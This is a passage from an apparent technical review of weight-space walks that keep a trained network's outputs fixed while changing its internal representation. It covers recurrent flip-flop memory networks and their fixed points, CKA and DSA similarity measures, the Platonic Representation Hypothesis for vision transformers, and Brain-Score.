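The third reason, which would apply even if the task loss stayed exactly constant, is that many different outputs have the same loss. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 to the labels cat, dog and horse, and the right answer is cat. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the 0.4. If the probabilities of dog and horse changed to 0.6 and 0, the loss would stay the same but the top label would change to dog.

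The vision transformer experiment from the first section measured how much this matters. The walks that preserved a loss used the squared-difference version, so the slope problem did not affect them. The table shows the percentage of probe images that kept the anchor's top label as the representation moved away.

| What the walk preserved | Numbers held fixed | CKA distance 0.2 | CKA distance 0.4 | CKA distance 0.6 |
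|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output scores | 512,000 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Average loss | 1 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 79.3 |

Most of the damage occurred by a distance of 0.2. The walks need to be compared at equal distances because those that preserved a loss changed the representation within a few steps, while the one that preserved all the scores took much longer. On 5,000 images outside the probe set, the walk that preserved all the scores again kept accuracy highest, but the other two did not differ consistently.

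Research on continual learning also supports using many separate constraints. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) describes a method that projects weight changes onto the null space of the losses on individual examples from an earlier task. When the method used only the average gradient instead, the network retained the earlier task no better than with PiSSA, a fine-tuning method without this projection.

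Preserving the outputs also requires no labels, and it preserves every loss that depends only on those outputs. But it excludes networks that perform the same task with different outputs. Someone testing a claim about the task may want to include those networks, which would require a looser constraint.

### How the size of the probe set matters

Huang and colleagues repeated a vision transformer walk with probe sets of different sizes, steering it to change which images were nearest neighbours in the network's representation. With more probe images, the network kept more of its accuracy on 5,000 other images, as expected. The representation also moved farther from the anchor, which is more surprising because a larger probe set imposes more constraints. They attribute this to the function drifting less, which let the walk take more steps before reaching the loss ceiling. However, they ran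 only one walk per probe size. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of probe images.

Because the probe set has only 512 images, some directions that look flat may change the outputs on other images. By a simple count, it would take about 22,000 images with 1,000 outputs each to impose as many constraints as the transformer has weights.

Tests on new inputs can reveal such changes. The vision transformer lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, but some of the altered recurrent networks failed sooner than the anchor when their inputs became weaker or rarer. Those networks can still serve as counterexamples to claims about behaviour on the original kind of inputs.

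### Searching beyond the neighbourhood of the anchor

An HNC walk can't normally cross a region of high loss to reach a separate group of solutions, just as a walk along the two-weight curve can't get from (1, 2) to (−1, −2). To search more widely, Huang and colleagues alternated between HNC and training new recurrent networks from scratch. Each walk moved away from all the networks found so far, and each new training run included a penalty for resembling them. This produced a chain of eight networks, all more than 99.9 percent accurate on the task. By a measure of how hidden activity changes over time, each new network was farther from every earlier one than two ordinary trained networks are from each other.

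They also suggest temporarily raising the loss ceiling, or giving the weights a small random push and then restoring the outputs.

### Prospects for language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an HNC walk on a language model. Huang and colleagues suggest it as future work, and propose preserving the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The closest work is Raghavan and colleagues' experiments on BERT, but they aimed to improve the model.

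The mathematics would change slightly. When a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, according to *What's in a Tree?* (2026), the Hessian of the standard training loss is the average of

JᵀFJ

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the output scores. If a walk matched the anchor's own probabilities, the same formula would apply at the anchor. With two possible tokens, F reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Directions would therefore look flatter wherever the model was confident, even if they changed its scores considerably. Matching the scores themselves would avoid this and bring back JᵀJ.

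Some evidence suggests that the linear approximation behind each step works for language models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tested this on 32 random changes to a model's weights. Where a change altered the most likely next token, the researchers checked whether the approximation predicted the same new token. They concluded that it was good enough for changes of the size they studied. This supports taking a single small step, but a walk of hundreds of steps would still need restoration and checks.

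For large models, the number of outputs could be harder to handle than memory. For a model with one billion weights, storing a single direction takes 4 GB at four bytes per weight. A block of 64 directions would need 256 GB, but the conjugate gradient method used for steering needs only a few directions in memory at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 50 million scores, so 20 such texts would produce as many scores as the model has weights. Many of the constraints from these scores would overlap, but calculating and comparing all the scores at every step would still take a lot of computation.

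## A recurrent memory network whose fixed points disappear

Huang and colleagues also used HNC to test a long-standing explanation of how recurrent networks remember. Feedback lets these networks keep information after an input ends. According to the explanation, they hold each memory as a pattern of activity that stays the same until the next input arrives.

### The three-bit flip-flop

The task has three input channels and three outputs. Each input is usually 0, with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own channel. The three signs are independent, so there are 2³ = 8 possible memories.

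One unit is enough to handle one channel. Suppose its activity is

h(t) = tanh(2·h(t − 1) + 4·u(t))

where u is the input and tanh is a smooth function that keeps the activity between −1 and 1. With no input, an activity of 0.96 stays at 0.96, because tanh(2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.96, and the same is true of −0.96. A pulse of +1 moves the activity from −0.96 to 0.97, and it then settles at 0.96.

A fixed point is a pattern of hidden activity that does not change while the input is off. The fixed points at 0.96 and −0.96 are stable, meaning nearby activity moves toward them. Zero is also a fixed point, but unstable, because an activity of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, then 0.04, and so on. Three such units, one per channel, perform the whole task. Their eight stable fixed points, (±0.96, ±0.96, ±0.96), are the corners of a cube.

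Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, found the same arrangement in a trained network of 1,000 units that nobody had designed to work this way. They searched for fixed points by minimising

q(x) = ½·|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the rate at which the hidden activity x changes. This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. Starting from 600 patterns that occurred while the network performed the task, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles, which attract activity from every direction except one. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

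The saddles act as thresholds between memories. As Sussillo and Barak increased the size of a pulse, the activity passed closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory. Once the pulse was large enough, the activity went to the new memory instead.

### Comparing how activity changes over time

CKA compares how two networks arrange their activity patterns, but not the rules by which one pattern leads to the next. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare those rules. It has three steps:

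1. Record each network's hidden activity, and join the activity at each moment to the activity at several earlier moments.
2. For each network, fit a matrix A that predicts the next of these combined patterns from the current one.
3. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices most alike, and measure the difference that remains, ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖.

The eigenvalues of A determine how different components of the activity change at each step. A component with eigenvalue 0.5 halves, one with eigenvalue 1 stays constant, and one with eigenvalue −1 changes sign.

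Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 flip-flop networks across four architectures, two activation functions and various random starts. All of them had the cube of stable fixed points. Comparing their geometry separated the networks by architecture, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero. This is good evidence for a claim about training, because so many different networks learned the same mechanism.

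DSA distances need care, however. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that two systems compute in the same way if relabelling the states of one turns its rule into the other's. Some relabellings stretch or skew the activity, which a rotation cannot undo. For example, the matrices

[[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]]

describe the same dynamics in different coordinates, but no rotation or reflection turns one into the other, so their DSA distance is above zero. Two systems that do differ can also have a distance of zero, because the rotation that aligns their matrices need not correspond to any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues conclude that neither a small nor a large distance settles the question.

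Huang and colleagues compare the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices, which are 0.9 and 0.5 for both matrices above. This avoids the problem with skewed coordinates but still allows false matches. Standard DSA also does not separate a network's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that does.

### What the walks found

Huang and colleagues trained five anchors with 64 units each. They stopped training when the mean squared error fell below 0.00005, and they set the loss ceiling for the walks at 0.01. At the ceiling, a typical output would be off by 0.1 from its target of +1 or −1, up from about 0.007 at the end of training. The walks therefore allowed the exact outputs to change much more than the answers. All 131 networks in the main comparison, including points along the walks, were more than 99.9 percent accurate.

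The researchers ran nine walks from each anchor: three undirected, three that increased the CKA distance from the anchor, and three that increased the DSA distance. During the undirected walks, a continuous set of activity patterns replaced the eight fixed points. This set had eight distinct regions, one for each memory.

To see how such a network keeps its outputs steady, they divided its activity into two parts. The output is a weighted sum of the activity of the 64 units. With three outputs, only three directions of hidden activity affect the current output, and these form the readout subspace. Activity in the other 61 directions, called readout-null, has no effect on the current output, although the recurrent weights can carry its influence into later ones. (These are directions of activity, unlike the null space of the weights that HNC follows.)

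Without input, the undirected endpoint's activity formed eight compact points in the readout subspace. In the readout-null directions, the activity kept drifting but stayed within eight separate clusters.

By both CKA and DSA, the undirected walks ended about as far from their anchors as independently trained networks are from one another, so neither distance was large enough to show that the fixed points had disappeared. The steered walks went farther with smaller changes to the weights, and they changed the number of fixed points. In a larger comparison of 470 networks, the ten anchors and forty other trained networks had almost the same representation, while the steered walks reached distances several times the spread among those fifty. In weight space, however, every walk stayed closer to its own anchor than to any other anchor.

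### Drift that the memory may not need

It is possible to remove every stable fixed point from a network without changing how it stores a memory. Take the one-unit memory from above and add a second unit with activity

g(t) = tanh(−2·g(t − 1))

and no connection to the output or to the first unit. Unless it starts at exactly zero, the second unit ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96. The combined network still has fixed points, such as (0.96, 0), but none of them is stable. The first unit stores its bit exactly as before.

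The undirected endpoint might be a more complicated version of this network, since its drift is mostly in directions that the readout doesn't use. If so, the fixed points would really be gone, but the part of the network that holds the memory would still work as before. The drift may instead help maintain the memory through the recurrent weights. One could test this by replacing the drifting part of the activity with its average for the current memory and checking whether later outputs remain correct.

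### Are the new networks damaged?

Huang and colleagues tested whether the walks merely damage a good solution until it barely works. They ran the networks from the ends of the walks under conditions that did not occur in training. They disturbed the hidden activity, left the networks without input for longer, and changed the size and frequency of the pulses.

| Endpoint of the walk | Fixed points | Weaknesses compared with the anchor |
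|---|---|---|
| Undirected | The eight stable ones disappeared | Weak pulses, strong pulses |
| CKA-steered | Number changed | Disturbed hidden activity |
| DSA-steered | Number changed | Weak pulses, rare pulses, long periods without input |

The sceptic is partly right. Each endpoint is more fragile than the anchor in some respect. The undirected endpoint fails on strong pulses, and its recurrent weights came to amplify activity more during the walk. But the endpoints have different weaknesses, and these don't matter for claims about the original conditions.

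The original conditions required little long-term memory. In training, each channel had a 30 percent chance of a pulse at every time step, so all three channels were silent on about 34 percent of steps, and the chance of five silent steps in a row was only about 0.5 percent. A network could forget everything after ten silent steps and still score almost perfectly. The DSA-steered endpoint is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that long-lasting memory needs fixed points, because its memory decays during long silences. The undirected endpoint is a better one because Huang and colleagues report no such decay for it.

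To test whether further training would undo the walks, they also resumed ordinary gradient descent on the task for 8,000 steps from the steered endpoints. The loss fell, but the weights moved far less than in training from a random start. The CKA and DSA distances that the walks had created remained, and the networks did not move back toward the anchor.

This shows that the task loss does not slope back toward the original solution. It is limited evidence of stability, because the gradient is nearly zero along flat directions. Noise or a penalty on large weights could still move the networks slowly. The reported results also cover only the steered endpoints, so they don't show whether the drifting network from the undirected walk would recover its fixed points.

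### Fewer units and more mechanisms

Huang and colleagues also steered a walk toward a network with fewer working units. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, one can delete it without changing anything else. For each unit, the steering objective included the term

exp(−s²/2σ²)

where s is the overall size of the unit's outgoing weights. The term is 1 when these weights are zero and close to 0 when they are large. The team started with a large σ, which shrinks the outgoing weights of all units, and then reduced it so that the walk concentrated on units whose weights were already small.

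After the walk, the network still got every answer right with 53 of its 64 units deleted, though its mean squared error rose slightly. The remaining 11 units had about 5 percent of the original weights. The anchor made mistakes even at the smallest deletion tested. It needs most of its units because of how training distributed the computation across them, since the hand-built example shows that three units can be enough.

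The chain of eight networks, which alternated walks with new training runs, contained several mechanisms. The first walk left only a few stable fixed points. The next two networks trained from scratch had none, and the last round produced a network with more stable fixed points than memories. Gradient descent can therefore find solutions without stable fixed points, at least when a penalty pushes it away from the usual solution.

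In the networks without stable fixed points, the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix were concentrated near +1 and −1. These values correspond to a component that fades slowly and one that changes sign at every step, much like the two units in the alternating example. If the activity in these networks alternates between two patterns for each memory, looking at every second time step would make the fixed points reappear. The mechanism would then be closer to the anchor's than the absence of fixed points suggests.

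### Training networks to be hard to predict from

In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) look for alternative solutions by training new networks from scratch instead of starting from a trained network's weights. They first train a reference network in the ordinary way. They then train a second network on the same task, penalizing it if a linear regression can predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. A third network is penalized if its activity predicts that of either of the first two, and so on. The penalty covers only readout-null activity, which does not affect the output, because any network that gives the right outputs must share the rest.

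They chose this penalty because a network can lower its CKA with the reference without changing its mechanism. For example, suppose three units hold the three bits as +1 or −1. Now add nine units that all carry the product of the three bits and have no effect on anything else. Over the eight memories, the CKA between the old and new activity is only

√(3/(3 + 9²)) ≈ 0.19

although the original three units are still there and still do all the work. A regression from the new activity to the old one can give the nine extra units a weight of zero, so its prediction is perfect and the penalty would detect the copy. Qian and Pehlevan proved that irrelevant activity can also suppress the correlation of similarity matrices and the prediction score in the opposite direction.

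A CKA-steered walk has the same loophole, so the large CKA distances that Huang and colleagues report are not enough to establish a new mechanism. The changes in the fixed points are better evidence.

On the flip-flop task, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks with different random starts and initial weight sizes. Regressions could predict each network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. The first penalised network had no fixed points that stabilised the eight outputs, and its activity oscillated around unstable fixed points instead. The second had fixed points at all eight corners of the cube in its readout subspace, but they were unstable.

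Both penalised networks made slight but visible errors in their outputs, so they are not exact equivalents of the reference. However, the second penalised network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the inputs were very noisy. The task was also harder than Huang and colleagues' version in one way, because each channel had only a 10 percent chance of a pulse per time step. The probability of five steps in a row without a pulse on any channel was therefore about 21 percent.

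This method trains each penalised network from scratch, so it can reach solutions far from the reference. Unlike a walk, however, it doesn't show whether a path of good solutions connects them to the reference.

### Why ordinary training might favour fixed points

*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests, based on a simpler task, why ordinary training runs keep finding the cube when so many other solutions exist. In this task, a linear recurrent network receives a brief stimulus and must reproduce its value after a delay τ. Its output can be anything at other times.

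They looked for networks that solve this task with the smallest combined penalty on the size of the weights and the amount of activity. When the penalty on large weights is high, the best network keeps the stimulus in a single pattern of activity that barely fades. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds nearly the same solution if one prevents the recurrent weights from becoming unstable.

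When activity is heavily penalized, a different kind of network does better by passing the stimulus along a chain of up to N units. The signal starts very weak, and each stage amplifies it so that it reaches full strength near the readout time. The total squared activity cannot be lower than τ/N, and a long chain can come within a constant factor of this limit. But the chain needs much larger weights, and it amplifies noise along with the signal.

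The conflict between low activity and low noise applies to every linear network that solves the task. Let x(t) be the activity that a stimulus of size 1 produces at time t, and let q(t) be the sensitivity of the final output to a small disturbance of each unit at that time. The stimulus must reach the output at full strength, so x(t)·q(t) = 1 throughout the delay. If the activity is small, the sensitivity must therefore be large. Adding up over the delay gives

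(total squared activity) × (total squared sensitivity) ≥ τ²

In the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues studied, networks with small hidden activity were also robust to noise in the weights. In recurrent networks, keeping activity small conflicts with resisting noise in that activity.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained nonlinear networks to remember whether a stimulus was +1 or −1. When training penalized large weights heavily relative to activity, the networks stored the answer at stable fixed points. When this relative penalty fell below a critical value, the stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks used brief, precisely timed bursts of activity that were more sensitive to noise.

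This makes it plausible that a preference for small weights explains the usual flip-flop solution, but doesn't prove it, because a flip-flop network must produce the right output all the time and cannot limit its activity to one known moment. The analysis also doesn't explain the drifting networks, since the undirected walks were not designed to reduce activity.

Brains may strike a different balance. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce a signal from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a cue. The networks that best matched the mice's later activity and responses to disturbances were trained with noise and an intermediate pressure to keep activity low. A preference for small weights alone did not produce the best match.

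### Which claims about fixed points survive

The claim about the network still holds, because the anchors store their memories at eight stable fixed points. The claim about training also holds, because the 240 networks of Ostrow and colleagues and the anchors of Huang and colleagues all had the cube, and the 40 ordinary networks of Qian and Pehlevan were almost perfectly predictable from one another.

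On the flip-flop task, repeated training kept producing the same internal structure, so it took a walk or a penalty to show that the structure was optional. Repeated training did produce several internal structures for the task in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which warns that studying a single training run can lead to overly specific conclusions.

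The usual claim that the flip-flop task requires stable fixed points is false as stated. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), for example, states that a one-channel flip-flop "requires the creation of stable fixed points". The two-unit network with the alternating unit is an exact counterexample, because it holds one bit indefinitely and has no stable fixed point. The drifting network shows that a walk from an ordinary trained network can also lead to a solution without stable fixed points, although its outputs match the anchor's only approximately.

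The task still requires the hidden activity to stay in eight separate regions while there is no input. The output depends only on the current hidden activity, so two memories that require different outputs can never share an activity pattern. In the readout subspace, these regions must lie near the corners of a cube, because the correct outputs do. If the network also has to withstand noise for a long time, each region must draw the activity back after a small disturbance. A stable fixed point is the simplest way to do this, but a repeating cycle can do it too.

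## Vision transformers: similarity to other models and to the brain

Separately trained flip-flop networks repeatedly learned the same mechanism, although others would have worked. Large networks trained on photographs or text also tend to resemble one another, even when their designs and training data differ. This could be because good performance requires a particular representation, or because training tends to produce it. Huang and colleagues ran walks on vision transformers to see how far the representation could change while the outputs stayed nearly fixed.

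### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. A photograph of a beach and a written description of it both originate from the same beach, so a good vision model and a good language model might represent the beach in similar ways.

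Huh and colleagues' evidence relies heavily on a score called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the ten other inputs with the most similar hidden activity in each network. The input's score is the fraction of the ten that appear on both lists. They average this over all inputs and report the highest average for any pair of layers. When they compared vision models with language models on images paired with text, the score rose with the language model's performance.

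They suggested several reasons. Fewer representations work for many hard tasks than for a few easy ones, and larger networks are both more likely to find a good representation and more strongly biased toward simple solutions. Comparing trained networks can't separate the effect of any shortage of suitable representations, which would come from the task, from the effect of the bias toward simplicity, which comes from training, because all of the networks have been trained.

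### How much of the convergence is real

Similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić trace this to width and depth. Width matters because, with many units and few inputs, some of the activity will match by chance. For two networks with d units each and independent random activity on n inputs, the standard CKA estimate is about

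d/(n + d)

Unrelated networks with as many units as inputs would score about 0.5. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. That is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, regardless of network width.

Depth affects the similarity score because researchers report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

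To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network, so that its activity for one input was compared with the other network's activity for a different input. They then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models' performance rose, the paired networks became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

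*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It shows that correcting the maximum CKA over layers for chance can itself remove the trend. For example, if one pair of layers can reach 0.5 by chance, a genuine similarity of 0.5 between two other layers no longer counts, even if chance would give those layers only 0.1. The paper leaves open whether the overall arrangement of inputs also converges.

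Similarity also depends on which models and inputs are compared. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether vision models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. This depended mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size. Among language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks and only 0.612 between trained ones, so a shared architecture can produce high similarity without training.

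The best-supported part of the hypothesis is currently that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

### Moving a vision transformer away from itself

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. It keeps another list for an extra item, the class token, which gathers information from the patches at every layer. The model computes its output scores from the class token's list after the last layer.

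The anchor was ViT-S, the 22-million-weight ImageNet classifier from the earlier sections. Huang and colleagues held its 1,000 output scores fixed on 512 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes that Huh and colleagues had also used. They compared 13 representations: the class token after each of the 12 layers and again just before the readout. The walk lowered the highest CKA among all pairs of these representations, so it could not succeed merely by moving a representation to a different layer.

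They ran the walk with five random probe sets. By the end, the weights had moved by only 1.3 percent of their overall size, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images for which the right label scores highest) had fallen by less than one percentage point. Yet the altered networks were less similar to the anchor than any of seven trained models that differed in size, architecture, training objective and data, and even less similar than an untrained vision transformer.

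The comparison with the untrained network is less extreme than it sounds, because random weights still pass on some information about an image. Two photographs with similar colours or layouts may therefore produce similar activity even before training. The walk may have removed some of this basic similarity. Huang and colleagues compared the images within the five pairs that each network represented as most alike. The altered network's pairs were still alike in content and colour, but their spatial layouts were little more alike than those of random pairs. Five pairs per network are too few to conclude much about the representation as a whole.

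The scores also cover only the class token. Most of the information about an image passes through the patch tokens, and the walk could have reorganised the class token while barely changing them. Measuring CKA on the patch tokens would show whether they changed too.

### Testing for damage

Damaging a network would also change its representation, so Huang and colleagues tested the altered networks on images they had not used to constrain the walk. These were other ImageNet photographs and three more sets with the same labels: newly collected photographs, artistic renderings, and sketches.

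One of their measures was error consistency, which compares which images two networks get right:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time, they will agree on 68 percent of images by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 93.6 percent, their error consistency is 0.8.

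The altered networks had an error consistency of about 0.8 with the anchor on all four sets. Their labels matched the anchor's less often on renderings and sketches than on photographs, partly because networks make more errors on those images and two wrong labels can differ.

For comparison, the team repeated the last stage of the anchor's training, fine-tuning on ImageNet, with two other random seeds. The altered networks agreed with the anchor about as well as the two reseeded networks did, and usually better. The altered networks also agreed with the anchor more than a separately trained ViT-S did.

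Huang and colleagues also added random noise to the anchor's weights. When the noise reduced accuracy as much as the walk had, CKA stayed above 0.98. Even noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance left the network more similar to the anchor than the walk did, so the walk's loss of accuracy doesn't explain the low similarity.

### Could the walk exploit the similarity score?

The walk followed the gradient of CKA, so it may have lowered the score without reorganising much else. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy et al., 2024) describes work by Davari and colleagues, who showed that targeted changes can move CKA almost arbitrarily while a network's behaviour stays the same. CKA is especially sensitive to moving a subset of inputs together to a different part of the activity space.

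Moving a single input can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose the hidden activity for 512 images varies equally in ten directions, and one typical image is then moved far away in an eleventh direction that the readout ignores. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and new activity falls toward √10/512 ≈ 0.006, although the other 511 images keep exactly the same arrangement. The mutual nearest-neighbour score would stay above 0.99, because only the images that had the moved image as a neighbour would lose a match.

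During the walks, CKA also fell on photographs that the team had not used for steering, so the change was not limited to a few particular images. The nearest-neighbour score, which the team had not steered, fell by a comparable amount. These results rule out the crudest exploits, but a network could still amplify activity that has little effect on its output, as in the flip-flop example, where nine irrelevant units lowered CKA to 0.19. Such a change could affect every image and alter its nearest neighbours while leaving the old representation intact.

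Something like this probably happened just before the readout, which linearly maps ViT-S's 384 features to 1,000 scores. If all 384 directions affect the scores, a linear formula can recover the anchor's features from its scores. The altered network gives nearly the same scores on the probe images, and these are a linear function of its own features. A linear formula can therefore recover the anchor's features from the altered network's, except in directions that barely affect the scores. The low CKA here must come from uneven stretching or from changes in those directions. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the computation from there to the output is nonlinear.

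A regression that predicts the anchor's activity from the altered network's could test whether the old representation also survives in earlier layers. Qian and Pehlevan used a similar regression for recurrent networks.

### Steering by nearest neighbours

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time trying to lower the mutual nearest neighbours score. As with CKA, they used a smooth version of the score to steer the network and reported the exact score. In the smooth version, an image counts less as a neighbour the farther it lies beyond the tenth-nearest image.

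| | Steered by CKA | Steered by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the anchor on the steered score | Below all trained models and the untrained one | Below all trained models, above the untrained one |
| Loss of accuracy on ImageNet | Under one percentage point | Larger |
| Error consistency with the anchor | About 0.8 | About 0.75 |
| Agreement with the anchor, compared with a new fine-tuning seed | About equal or higher | Lower |

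The networks steered by nearest neighbours gave the same label as the anchor on about 85 percent of ImageNet photographs but only about 60 percent of sketches. Even so, noise doesn't explain their low similarity to the anchor. Noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount moved the weights about five times as far as the steering did, yet left the network more similar to the anchor than any separately trained model was.

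The main finding is therefore not specific to CKA, but the evidence for equivalence is weaker when the walk changes neighbours directly. The walks' settings may explain part of this difference, since larger probe sets preserved behaviour better in the earlier test.

The two kinds of walk also led to different places. By the CKA of the last hidden layer, the networks steered by nearest neighbours formed a tight cluster near the anchor, although their neighbours had changed considerably. Walks with different probe sets also went in different directions. When the team ran a second walk away from a CKA-steered endpoint instead of the anchor, the new endpoint and the first one were farther from each other than either was from the anchor. So the anchor has many alternatives nearby.

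### Other criticisms of CKA

The small-sample bias is less of a concern for these walks, because it raises scores and so can't by itself explain a low one. It could still distort the comparison with other models, because the models differ in size and the bias may raise some scores more than others.

*Dogs aren't Cars* argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates, and a high score mostly shows that both networks are good at the same task. But in the walk, the altered network was almost as good as the anchor and still had a low CKA with it, so being good at the same task doesn't guarantee a high score, though it may often produce one.

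CKA has advantages for comparing ordinary networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared nine similarity measures on 19 vision models. CKA separated trained models from untrained ones well and closely matched similarities in behaviour, while linear predictivity matched them only moderately. A measure with these strengths can still fail on a network that someone has deliberately steered to score low.

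### What the walks mean for the hypothesis

The altered networks are counterexamples to the claim that a network must arrange images much as other trained models do in order to classify ImageNet photographs well. The walk steered by nearest neighbours matters most here, because agreement on neighbours is the best-supported part of the Platonic hypothesis. This walk reproduced the anchor's outputs less faithfully, but that is less of a problem here because the claim is only about classifying well.

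The walks don't refute the claim about training, because Huh and colleagues described a trend among models trained in ordinary ways. Huang and colleagues suggest that models look alike because training samples only a narrow part of the available solutions. This is plausible, but the walks don't show whether the data, the objective or the optimizer causes the narrowing.

*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* seems to support the opposite conclusion. During training, the researchers pushed more than 60 large vision models toward or away from a reference representation drawn from a theoretical model, a pretrained network or brain recordings. The models pushed away did worse at the task, and the researchers conclude that alignment matters for performance.

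The two results are compatible. A penalty during training can make good solutions harder to find, even if some with low similarity exist. The altered networks also lost a little accuracy, so low similarity may itself reduce accuracy, although the CKA-steered walk suggests that the reduction can be small.

Theiss, Fausten and Wichmann (2026), in *Representation can dissociate from function and behaviour in task-optimised vision networks*, also separate representation from function in image classifiers. According to Huang and colleagues, Theiss et al. impose the desired similarity score as a hard constraint instead of changing it gradually along a walk.

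### Moving one model toward another

Walks that can lower similarity should also be able to raise it. Huang and colleagues kept ViT-S as the anchor and steered it toward ViT-B, a larger vision transformer whose weights they left unchanged. They compared the two networks at 13 matching depths on 256 photographs from Places-365, and held the outputs of ViT-S on those photographs fixed.

The average CKA between the two networks rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with most of the gain in the middle and late layers, where the networks had differed most. ViT-S's top label stayed the same for 96 percent of the 256 photographs and about 90 percent of 5,000 new ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on the new photographs fell by slightly more than one percentage point.

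ViT-S could therefore have had a higher similarity than its original 0.78 while computing nearly the same function. The task does not seem to require high similarity or to fix its amount, which matters for explanations of convergence. Anyone who attributes a rise from, say, 0.7 to 0.8 to representing reality more accurately has to explain why the same model could score 0.96 with almost the same answers.

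However, the score of 0.96 comes from the photographs used for steering, so part of the gain might disappear on other images. With only 256 images, the small-sample bias could also be large. A bias-corrected score on new images would be better evidence.

### Brain-Score

Researchers compare vision models with each other and with brains. If brains and models approach a shared representation of the world, the factors that make models more alike should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this reasoning to connect the Platonic hypothesis with studies of the brain.

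Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how well a model's hidden activity predicts recordings from brains, and ranks models by the result. Huang and colleagues used one of its benchmarks, which contains the responses of 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques to 3,200 images of objects. This region is important for recognising objects. The calculation has five steps:

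1. Run the model on the same images and record the activity of one chosen layer.
2. Divide the images into ten groups. Using nine of the groups, fit a linear regression that predicts each site's response from the model's activity. The regression first compresses the activity to 25 components, which limits overfitting.
3. Predict the responses to the remaining group, and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded responses for each site.
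4. Take the median correlation over sites, then repeat with each group left out in turn and average the results.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, which is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials.

The noise ceiling is 0.82 for this benchmark. A median correlation of 0.55 would therefore give a score of about 0.67.

Brain-Score is a form of linear predictivity. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, linear predictivity depended more on a solution's family than on whether two networks computed the same function. One would therefore expect a walk to change Brain-Score too.

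### Raising and lowering the score

The regression in Brain-Score is difficult to differentiate, so Huang and colleagues steered with a simpler measure. They compressed the model's activity to 64 components, chosen at the anchor and then kept fixed. They fitted a regression on half of the steering images and measured how well it predicted the responses to the other half. The walks raised or lowered this measure while holding the model's output scores nearly fixed. They then calculated the official score at both ends.

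They did this for the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, which is a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and for ViT-S, which had the lowest score among the models they compared. The altered networks gave the same top label as the originals on at least 94 percent of images.

| Model | Score at the lower end | Score at the upper end | Range | What the score was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
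| Leaderboard model | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 | Images and sites used for steering |
| Leaderboard model | – | – | 0.039 | New images and new sites |
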